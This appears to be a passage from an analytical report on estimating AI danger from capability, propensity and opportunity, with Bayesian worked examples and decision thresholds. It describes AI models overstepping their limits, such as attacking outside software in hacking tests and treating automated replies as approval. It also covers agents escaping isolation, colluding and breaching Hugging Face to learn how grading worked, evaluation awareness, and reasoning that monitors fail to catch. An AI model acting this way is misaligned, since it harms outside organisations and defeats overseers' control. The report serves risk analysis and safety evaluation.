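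Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk avoidance, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give answers beyond what one knows. For each, they built about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability would hardly matter. An AI model assigned the bands by following written instructions. The researchers then gave the questions to twelve language models, first without special instructions and then with prompts pushing them to each of seven levels, from −3 to +3. They estimated θ as the value that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

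Most models moved as the prompts directed. The correlation between the requested level and the measured one was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The exceptions were mostly on introversion, where one model barely responded (0.12). Without prompting, the models differed a good deal, and Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking, at −2.79.

The propensity scores also helped slightly in predicting which questions a model would get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained one predictor on 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, and another on those ratings plus the propensity ratings. They tested both on six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities. On benchmarks left out of the training data, the second predictor scored 0.019 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks represented in the training data, there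 was no clear gain.

The steering result matters most for analyzing danger. If a sentence in the prompt can move a model from one end of a scale to the other, a measurement without that sentence gives little information about how the model will behave with it. P then depends on both the model and its instructions, so a tester has to specify the instructions. The four traits are also far from any catastrophe, and the questions are short. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models act over long periods or interact with others, and leave those cases to future work.

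*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October to 28 propensities, including the need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. The team released 8,376 questions but did not use them to measure any AI system. An AI model that rated the questions without seeing the intended bands matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level of both for 83.2%.

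### Whether a model stays within its limits

AISI has measured a tendency much closer to danger. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested whether models given a hard hacking exercise would attack outsiders to solve it. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target through software that the target relies on but somebody else maintains. The test imitates real incidents, including one at AISI in July, when agents exceeded the limits of an exercise in 10 of 122 runs.

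Each scenario named the systems the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In most scenarios the model began with a summary of this earlier work, so the testers could study a late stage of a long task without running all of it. Other AI models simulated every response the model received, and no real system was reachable. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking by Astra. This was sensible for a propensity test, because with the classifiers on, a low rate could have meant either that the model did not try or that they stopped it.

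The pre-release version of Astra tried to place harmful code in an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, and Souly and colleagues found no sign that the prompts encouraged them. Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

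Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour from Astra in early testing and added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore came from Astra interpreting vague limits loosely, but some of it continued even when the limits were clear. In the same scenarios without the added line, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written it.

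These are rates per run, whereas P concerns everything a model would do over a period. If a model met ten such situations in a year, and each independently carried a 29.2% chance of an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 97%. At a rate of 4 in 49, it would be 57%. P can therefore be high even when the rate per run is low, if the model does a great deal of work. However, the situations AISI chose are unusually tempting, and an attempt may fall well short of the severe harm an analyst has specified.

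A model can also hold back for reasons that are weak evidence of a good disposition. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions in simulation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 most often. When models held back, they wrote in their reasoning that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, or that it would run into practical obstacles. A model that stops because of an obstacle may go ahead when the obstacle is gone, so only restraint based on scope or harm is good evidence against P. The reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret, so any count of them is approximate.

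### When tests of the same model disagree

The two models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. The table compares AISI's result with those of four tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each run without some or all of the usual safeguards.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
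| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Attacked outside software during a hacking exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If all five tests measured a single willingness to overstep limits, the same model should do worse on every test. Astra may have learned to respect barriers it can see while still overstepping unstated limits, as the effect of AISI's extra line suggests. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra cannot have practised on them, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

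Differences in ability may also explain part of the gap in the last row. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model may stop or run out of time before it reaches the stage that counts. Astra's success on Zero Energy, where Sol always failed, makes this plausible. Averaging the five rows would hide these differences. An analyst concerned about attacks on outside software should give most weight to the last row, and one concerned about an office assistant making unauthorised payments, to the fourth.

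### Why a clean result can be weak evidence

A badly disposed model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Suppose that a well-disposed model always passes a propensity test, and that a badly disposed one misbehaves in 80% of tests it doesn't suspect but always behaves well when it suspects one. The table starts from a 25% probability of P and assumes that the model is certainly capable and that the probability of O is 20%.

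| How often a badly disposed model suspects the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio against P | P after a clean result | Danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 5 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 40% of the time | 52% | 1.9 | 14.8% | 3.0% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 1.1 | 23.5% | 4.7% |
| Always | 100% | 1 | 25% | 5% |

In the bottom row, no number of clean results would change the probability, so with enough suspicion, a propensity test has the same problem as a capability test on a sandbagging model. A dirty result still carries its full weight as evidence, because in this example only a badly disposed model produces one.

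A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also weaken the evidence from an attack. A model that thinks the test is simulated may attack an outsider it would leave alone in reality. Suppose badly disposed models attack in 30% of runs. If well-disposed models attack in 2%, the likelihood ratio for P is 15, and one attack raises the probability of P from 25% to 83%. If well-disposed models attack in 20% of runs because they think the test is a game, the ratio is 1.5, and one attack raises the probability only to 33%.

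Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness as the main limitation of their result, and think it may have driven some of Astra's attacks. Astra did notice genuine errors in the simulation. But in some runs it described the software's maintainer as a real human, or noted that its change would affect ordinary installations. When it attacked despite such thoughts, a belief that nothing was real does little to excuse the attack.

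Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so testers mostly look for suspicion in its written reasoning. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, though it can count only what a model writes down. It uses a separate term, *oversight gaming*, for when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to show. The distinction matters for the table above because a model that suspects a test but behaves as it would anyway doesn't weaken the evidence.

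Recent figures suggest that models' written reasoning may leave out some of what they suspect. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When testers prompted the models to evade oversight, monitors that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of the cases for Sol and less than 11% for Astra. Even if Astra never hides anything without being prompted to, a lack of suspicion in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that it suspects nothing than it was for Sol.

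An agent can also tell from its surroundings that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures meant to prevent this.

One remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary work, as OpenAI did in its simulation of internal coding tasks. A task that somebody really needed done gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the model's written reasoning, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

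Even a model that does not recognize a test can pass it by luck. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. Three hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only in situations like those tested. In a correction to Astra's system card a few days after the model's release, OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

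### What gives a system its opportunity

Evidence about O mostly concerns a model's surroundings, which people can inspect without guessing at its motives. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, divide these surroundings into three parts in a November 2025 report on loss of control:

| Part | Definition | What to examine | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
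| Deployment context | The intended use and the environment in which the system does it | Whether the setting is high-stakes, such as power grids, the military or AI research, and how a failure could spread to connected systems | Forgo some deployments |
| Affordances | The resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers | Every action that each tool or connection makes possible, and what could go wrong | Remove whatever the task does not need |
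| Permissions | What the system has authority to do with those affordances | Whether its authority exceeds what the task needs, and how much human oversight is left | Grant the minimum |

An email account is an affordance, and authority to send messages without a person's approval is a permission. Deployment context also matters, because a wrong message from the assistant may do more harm in a hospital than in a bookshop.

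Each part requires different evidence. Threat modelling and red-team exercises can show how far a failure would spread. An inventory of tools and network connections is evidence about affordances, and the actual access settings are evidence about permissions. A high score on a hacking benchmark is evidence about any of these only if the model could use its hacking skill to change them.

Stix and colleagues say they start here rather than with the model because policymakers could not yet act on a framework built on capabilities and propensities, though such a framework would be "intuitive and ideal". Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities a system would need to cause a loss of control, on what smaller abilities make these up, or on how much of each would be dangerous. Removing a connection doesn't require answers to these questions, because by the minimum bound a small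 enough O keeps danger improbable whatever C and P are.

Limiting opportunity also protects against errors that don't come from bad aims. Stix and colleagues argue that even if somebody solved alignment, systems would still malfunction occasionally. A system that deletes the wrong records because of a fault needs the same access as one that does so on purpose. P covers both cases, but a test for bad intentions will miss the fault.

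The framework still depends partly on capability, because what a system can do with a connection depends on its abilities. As with sandboxes, the analyst should list the possible actions with a capable system in mind. Stix and colleagues acknowledge one version of this problem when they warn that advanced systems might manipulate people into giving them more tools and authority.

O can also rise without anybody deciding to take a risk. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important settings with wider access. They think that, unless society manages this well, it will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. They base this forecast on incentives, give no numerical probability, and are describing systems in general. For a particular system,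 the forecast is a reason to estimate O for the whole period in question, not just for the day of the inspection.

### Finding an opportunity closed and closing it

Evidence that O is false and action that makes O false can lead to the same low probability in different ways. Suppose there is a 20% probability that a model's server has a usable route to the internet. A perfect audit would have a 20% chance of finding the route, which would raise the probability of O to 100%, and an 80% chance of ruling it out, which would lower it to zero. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 20%, so nobody can expect an audit to lower the probability of danger before seeing its result. Blocking the route lowers that probability whenever there was a route to block.

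The audit is useful because people can act on its findings. So are tests of C and P, but developers can usually change O faster. An engineer can remove a network connection in an afternoon, while retraining a model to behave better may take months and may only teach it to behave better in tests.

Reducing opportunity also limits how far other evidence can raise the probability of danger. If capability is certain, P is 25% and O is 20%, the probability of danger is 5%, and a propensity test that raised P to 100% would raise it to 20%. If the developer reduces O to 1%, the probability of danger falls to 0.25%, and the same test result would raise it only to 1%. A developer who expects evidence of a dangerous propensity can therefore limit its effect in advance.

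Developers restrict the models that worry them, so an analyst who sees that a model is heavily restricted may reasonably raise the estimates of C and P while lowering that of O. The developer learns nothing new about the model by imposing the restrictions. Because the restricted models are the more worrying ones, a survey might find more incidents among them than among unrestricted models, even if every restriction reduced the risk.

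A written rule also differs from a technical barrier. Telling a model to stay within a list of systems acts on P and not on O, because it leaves every connection in place. AISI's extra line worked in this way, and so does the confirmation policy that OpenAI gives its models, which sets out when they should stop and ask the user. In simulated office work, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. But it still relies on the model to ask, whereas a payment system that refused any transaction without a person's approval would not. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database after being told not to change the code, an instruction that had left its access intact.

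### Checking that a restriction works

A technical barrier can fail as well, so an analyst should count it only in proportion to the probability that it works. Suppose a restriction brings O down to 0.1% if it works as intended and leaves it at 20% if it doesn't. With capability certain and P at 25%, the probability of danger depends on confidence in the restriction:

| Probability that the restriction works | Probability of O | Probability of danger |
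|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.52% |
| 99% | 0.30% | 0.075% |
| 99.9% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

If the analyst is 90% confident that the restriction works, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the 10% chance that it fails. To bring the danger down to 0.1%, the earlier example of an acceptable risk, the analyst would have to be at least 98.5% sure that it works. A stricter restriction would hardly help if the analyst were no surer that it worked. Even one that reduced O to zero whenever it worked would leave a danger of 0.5% at 90% confidence.

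Experts make mistakes of this kind. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, but Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models' success is slightly weaker evidence of capability than AISI intended, but it is also direct evidence that a barrier can be missing from a network that specialists have designed and reviewed. In AISI's July exercise, the agents were meant to stay within the simulated network, but live internet access was on, and according to OpenAI nobody had told them how they could use it.

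Verifying the restriction means trying to get past it. Suppose the analyst starts out 90% confident that it works, and a red team would find a flaw 80% of the time if there were one. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the restriction works rise from 9:1 to 45:1, a probability of 97.8%, which is still short of 98.5%. A second team that does not share the first one's blind spots would raise the probability to 99.6%. Rereading the design documents would add much less, because they would not show a misconfigured router.

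The attackers in such a test should be at least as capable as the model that the restriction is meant to contain. AISI has published a benchmark for sandbox escapes and has used leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. If a model searches its own enclosure, the result depends partly on its disposition, because a badly disposed model might find a flaw and not report it. Testers could plant a few known flaws first and count how many the model reports, but a model that recognised the planted flaws could report only those.

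## What real incidents show

In every test described so far, the testers supplied or simulated at least one of the three conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI believed they could not reach the internet. The ceiling on evidence about one condition does not apply to such an event, because the event required all three conditions.

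The proof of the ceiling assumes that a capable system is equally likely to produce the evidence whether it is dangerous or harmless. A capable but harmless system never carries out an unauthorised attack that does real damage. Let D be harm of that kind and size during the period in question, and let I be the event that the system caused it. Then:

Pr(I | C, but not both P and O) = 0, and so Pr(D | I) = 1

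Investigators can be wrong about what happened, so a report of an incident is slightly weaker evidence than the incident itself. If a report is 1,000 times as likely when the system did the damage as when it did not, it raises the probability of danger from 1% to 91%. Three passed capability tests with the same combined ratio raised it only to 4.98%, because they were evidence about capability alone.

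### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. METR carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

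OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five data sets that appeared to be connected with hacking benchmarks.

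Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They had found other ways to produce the required answer, but they expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions. In a rough classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the main motive was understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Hiding the solutions to prevent such attacks would therefore remove only the second motive.

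The grader the agents worried about did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An analyst who asked what the agents stood to gain from an attack would have answered "nothing" and put P too low. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR found that at most six agents considered alerting a human and that none tried to.

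OpenAI already had evidence against its belief that the agents were isolated. In May, agents in training had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service inside its research environment. It made repairs and restarted the tests two days later, but by 8 July agents were online again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Repairing the last known flaw had left others open, so the repair gave OpenAI little reason to put O close to zero.

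### When everyone believes the opportunity is absent

OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found three of the four intrusions mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they occurred in six of 141,006 test runs and affected three real organisations. The prompts stated that everything was simulated and that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the tests, knew that the connection was live. An analyst who relied on their account would have put O near zero for runs in which the live connection made it high. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

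The mistake about O also affected P. Because the prompts falsely stated that there was no internet access, the models at first mistook real companies for part of the exercise and attacked them as instructed. Anthropic thinks that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The false statement removed a reason for restraint in exactly the runs where the barrier was missing, so the two conditions were not independent.

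The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Response to the signs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation | Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems |
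| Internal research model | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped | Had already compromised one company's application |

All three cases satisfy P as defined here, since each model took the harmful action, but they support different predictions about future behavior. Opus 4.7 continued even with correct information, so correcting the prompt might not be enough to stop it. The research model's conduct suggests that it would usually leave a target alone once it knew the target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

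### The same system in the same setting

An analyst can be confident that the research model would do something similar if OpenAI repeated the test with the same safeguards. The number of agents adds less to this confidence than it might seem to, because they were copies of two models and read each other's messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. When agents follow one another like this, 700 participants are much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

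OpenAI has since shut down the research model and stopped the test, so O for that model is now far lower than in July. The incident proves that all three conditions held then. Whether they hold next year depends on how well the changes work. The setting was also part of the problem, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model took administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

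### Other systems of the same kind

An incident involving one system is also evidence about P and O for similar systems, so it can raise the ceiling for a model that has never caused harm. Suppose the analyst's 5% comes from a record of 20 capable systems, one of which met both P and O within a year. The analyst then finds that five of ten more capable systems carried out unauthorised attacks. The combined record is 6 systems out of 30, so the ceiling for the next capable system rises from 5% to 20%. The figure of ten is invented, but five is the total number of models involved in OpenAI's and Anthropic's July disclosures.

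The new model still has a 20% probability of being capable, and its capability tests work as before:

| Tests passed | Danger with a ceiling of 5% | Danger with a ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 4.98% | 19.9% |

Every figure is four times as high, although nobody has learned anything new about this model's abilities. For a model that has passed three tests, the figure rises from about 5% before the incidents to about 20% after them.

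How far the ceiling should move depends on three judgements. The first is how firmly the analyst held the original 5%. If that figure had come from 10 systems in 200, the new one would be 15 in 210, or about 7%. The second is how many similar systems had no incident. With 40 new systems instead of 10, the record would be 6 in 60, or 10%. The third is whether the incidents were separate. OpenAI's two models took part in the same attack, and counting them as one system gives 5 in 29, or about 17%.

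The analyst also has to decide which systems are similar to the five in the incidents. Those models were all taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, so the revised ceiling applies best to other models tested under the same conditions. Applying it to a customer-service assistant with no network tools would be a mistake.

### Far graver harm

A breach of one company establishes much less about a catastrophe, which would require different capabilities, a willingness to do much worse things, and the failure of more safeguards. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. It did find that they occasionally held back. One agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to get access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first complied. This is weak evidence of restraint,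 since the agents went on hacking.

Other findings are evidence of greater danger. Together the agents achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. An analyst estimating C for a graver harm should therefore consider what a large group of agents could do. OpenAI also took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had ended a week earlier, and a slow response would matter more if the harm were irreversible.

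The incident can still change the analyst's estimate. Suppose the more serious harm has a probability of 0.1%, and that 90% of the systems that would cause it would first cause an incident like this one, as would 20% of all other systems. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the probability rises to about 0.45%. As with capability evidence, an incident can raise the probability of catastrophe by a large factor only if the incident itself had seemed unlikely.

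Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero", even after the July breach at his own company. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate, and that measuring failures like the breach doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes. That is correct, so the breach can't confirm Delangue's figure or supply a better one. It should still change the estimate of anyone who found it surprising.

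### How incidents come to notice

People hear mostly about the AI systems that do damage. This matters little when judging one of those systems, but it can badly distort an estimate of how often capable systems do damage. If 1% of capable systems cause an incident each year, there is a 95% chance of at least one incident a year among 300 of them. If the rate is 4%, the chance is almost 100%. An analyst who hears only that an incident has happened can therefore hardly tell the two rates apart, and needs to know how many systems there were. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly warns that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

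Selection can also make incidents seem rarer than they are. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking for them. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents.

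According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones. A log would correct the count of incidents, but to calculate a rate, companies would also have to publish how many systems they ran, for how long and with what access.

### Whether the tests provoked the conduct

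OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. Its figures support this. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join in if OpenAI let them reason for longer. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often models attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers use.

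This is a good reason not to apply the revised ceiling unchanged to ordinary products, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. A hundredfold reduction would lower a rate of 10% per run to 0.1%, which still gives an 86% chance of at least one attack in 2,000 independent runs.

Provocations also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in training tried to get past its restrictions because a spreadsheet task referred to files that it couldn't open. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, partly because it sometimes earned a reward. Developers who give agents long, difficult tasks on imperfect infrastructure will keep creating such situations by accident, so for them the incident is evidence about their normal work.

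### What a clean record shows

A model attacked a real company in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs that brought the model into contact with a real company, which are the only runs where it could attack one. If there were only 60 such runs, the rate would be 10%. A long record without incidents can be weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

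Suppose there is a 25% probability that a model is badly disposed, and that a badly disposed model attacks in 20% of its real opportunities while a well-disposed one never does. The model then completes 1,000 runs with no known attack. The probability that it is badly disposed depends on how many of those runs offered a real opportunity, and on how many attacks the developer would have noticed:

| Real opportunities in 1,000 runs | Every attack noticed | Half of attacks noticed |
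|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| 30 | 0.04% | 1.4% |

The 1,000 runs in the top row show that the model had no opportunity to cause harm, but they are not evidence about its disposition. The lack of opportunity is a good reason to expect no harm for as long as it lasts. If the developer later gives the model wider access, the clean record will no longer be a reason to expect safe behavior.

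## Which conjunct to test next

An analyst who can run only one more test must choose whether to test capability, propensity or opportunity. Suppose there is a 90% probability that a model can take over a well-defended network, a 5% probability that the model or its user would attempt it, and a 50% probability that access and weak safeguards would let the attempt succeed. If these conditions are independent, the probability of danger is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.25%.

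### Ceilings as a measure of importance

The ceiling for evidence about one conjunct is the product of the other two probabilities:

| Conjunct | Probability now | Ceiling on danger | Largest possible rise in danger | Largest possible fall in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 2.5% | 0.25 points | 2.25 points |
| Propensity | 5% | 45% | 42.75 points | 2.25 points |
| Opportunity | 50% | 4.5% | 2.25 points | 2.25 points |

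Refuting any one of the three conjuncts would lower the probability of danger from 2.25% to zero. But confirming the propensity would raise it by 171 times as much as confirming the capability, because the analyst is already nearly sure of the capability and would be surprised to find the propensity.

Reliability engineers use the same quantity to rank the parts of a machine. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, explains the measure, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. A component's *Birnbaum importance* is the probability that the whole system works if the component certainly works, minus the probability that the system works if the component has certainly failed. If we treat danger as the system and the conjuncts as its components, the importance of capability is:

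Pr(D | C) − Pr(D | not C) = 2.5% − 0% = 2.5%

Danger is impossible without C, so the subtracted term is zero and the importance equals the ceiling. The same is true of P and O.

Rausand shows that two other calculations give the same number when the components are independent. The first is the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the component's. Raising P by one percentage point raises the probability of danger by 0.45 points, compared with 0.045 points for O and 0.025 for C. The second is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it doesn't. Propensity is critical whenever capability and opportunity both hold, which has a probability of 45%.

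In a system that needs every component, the least reliable one has the greatest importance. Rausand suggests starting a study with rough estimates, calculating each component's importance, and then spending most of the time getting good data for the most important ones. Extra work on data for the least important "may be considered a waste of time". In this model, following that advice means studying propensity and not capability.

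That advice needs some caution, because a component's importance does not depend on its own probability. Evidence about propensity could raise the probability of danger to at most 45% whether P was 1% or 60%. A perfect propensity test has only a 5% chance of raising the probability of danger to 45%, and a 95% chance of reducing it to zero. Importance also doesn't account for how much a test costs or how accurate it is.

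Links between the conjuncts cause a different problem. Miziuła and Navarro show in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that formulas for importance that agree when components are independent can give different answers when they are dependent. Suppose a badly disposed model would use its hacking skill to gain access, making O 90% probable for such a model but still 50% probable overall. If C remains independent, Birnbaum's original formula gives propensity (P) an importance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is the correct ceiling. A later formula switches P from false to true without changing the other conjuncts, which gives 45%. An analyst who expects a link should therefore ask how probable C and O would be if the model were badly disposed.

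### When a precaution is worth its cost

A high ceiling matters only if some decision depends on it. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) makes this point about weather forecasts, quoting the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". Forecasts gain value by changing what people do, and so do tests of AI systems.

Palmer and Richardson describe someone who can pay a cost K for a precaution that prevents a loss L. If the bad event has probability p, the expected loss without the precaution is pL. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than K, or when:

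p > K / L

The ratio K / L is the *action threshold*, t. If an evacuation costs a tenth of what a hurricane would destroy, a governor should order it when the probability of the hurricane exceeds 10%.

Suppose the precaution for the AI model is to delay its release for a month while engineers fix the safeguards, at a cost of $30 million. The threshold is 1% if the harm would cost $3 billion, 3% if it would cost $1 billion, and 10% if it would cost $300 million. These figures assume that the delay prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, each threshold doubles.

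The rule minimises the average loss, which may be the wrong aim for someone who could not recover from the worst outcome. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example of a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty and a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster raised false alarms on 8% of the days without a hazard. Minimising unusually large total losses required false alarms on 23% of those days. A government worried about an irreversible harm from AI has a similar reason to act at a probability below K / L.

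People with different costs and losses also need different thresholds, so assessors have a reason to publish probabilities as well as verdicts. Palmer and Richardson compared a single forecast of heavy rain in Europe with a set of forecasts that gave a probability. People with very low or very high thresholds would have done better relying on how often heavy rain usually falls than on the single forecast. The probability forecast was useful over a much wider range of thresholds. A report that a model is "safe to release" has the same weakness as the single forecast, because it builds in somebody else's threshold.

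### Which results can change the decision

Doctors face the same problem when they order tests. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US National Academies, advises ordering a test only if its result could change what the doctor does. A patient with typical angina has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%, but most doctors would start treatment either way.

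For the AI model, the table shows how evidence about each conjunct could affect the decision about the delay. The numbers in brackets are the likelihood ratios the evidence would need.

| Action threshold | Capability evidence | Propensity evidence | Opportunity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Can only cancel the delay (13.5 against C) | Can only cancel the delay (2.3 against P) | Can only cancel the delay (3.5 against O) |
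| 3% | Cannot change the decision | Can justify the delay (1.4 for P) | Can justify the delay (2 for O) |
| 10% | Cannot change the decision | Can justify the delay (5.4 for P) | Cannot change the decision |

With a threshold of 1%, the delay is already worthwhile, because the probability of danger is 2.25%. Another successful hacking test could raise that probability to at most 2.5%, which wouldn't change the decision. Only evidence against one of the conjuncts could make immediate release the better choice. Evidence against capability would have to lower C from 90% to below 40% to do so.

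If the threshold for delaying release is 3%, the developer should release the model unless new evidence raises the estimate above 3%. Evidence about propensity or opportunity could do that, because both have ceilings above 3%. Capability evidence has a ceiling of 2.5%, so even a thousand successful tests would not justify a delay. If the threshold is 10%, opportunity evidence cannot justify a delay either.

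Stephenson derives a similar condition from error rates. A warning system improves on never acting only if its warnings are sufficiently more common before real events than at other times. If the probability of danger is 2.25% and the threshold for acting is 3%, warnings must be at least 1.34 times as common before real events. Dangerous models would pass a capability test that no incapable model could pass only 1.11 times as often as harmless models, because about 90% of the harmless models are capable too.

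### When the harm is vast

The best case for using capability results as triggers comes from harms so large that t falls far below the ceiling. If the harm would cost $300 billion, the threshold for a $30 million delay is 0.01%. Danger of 2.25% is 225 times that, and the delay became worthwhile long before anybody was sure of the capability. Danger equals the probability of capability times the ceiling r, so it passes the threshold when:

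Pr(C) > t / r

Here, t / r is 0.01% divided by 2.5%, or 0.4%. A developer in this position should act on the first credible sign of the capability, because waiting for a conclusive demonstration would delay the precaution far too long. This reasoning fits OpenAI's decision in August to delay parts of Astra's development because it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability.

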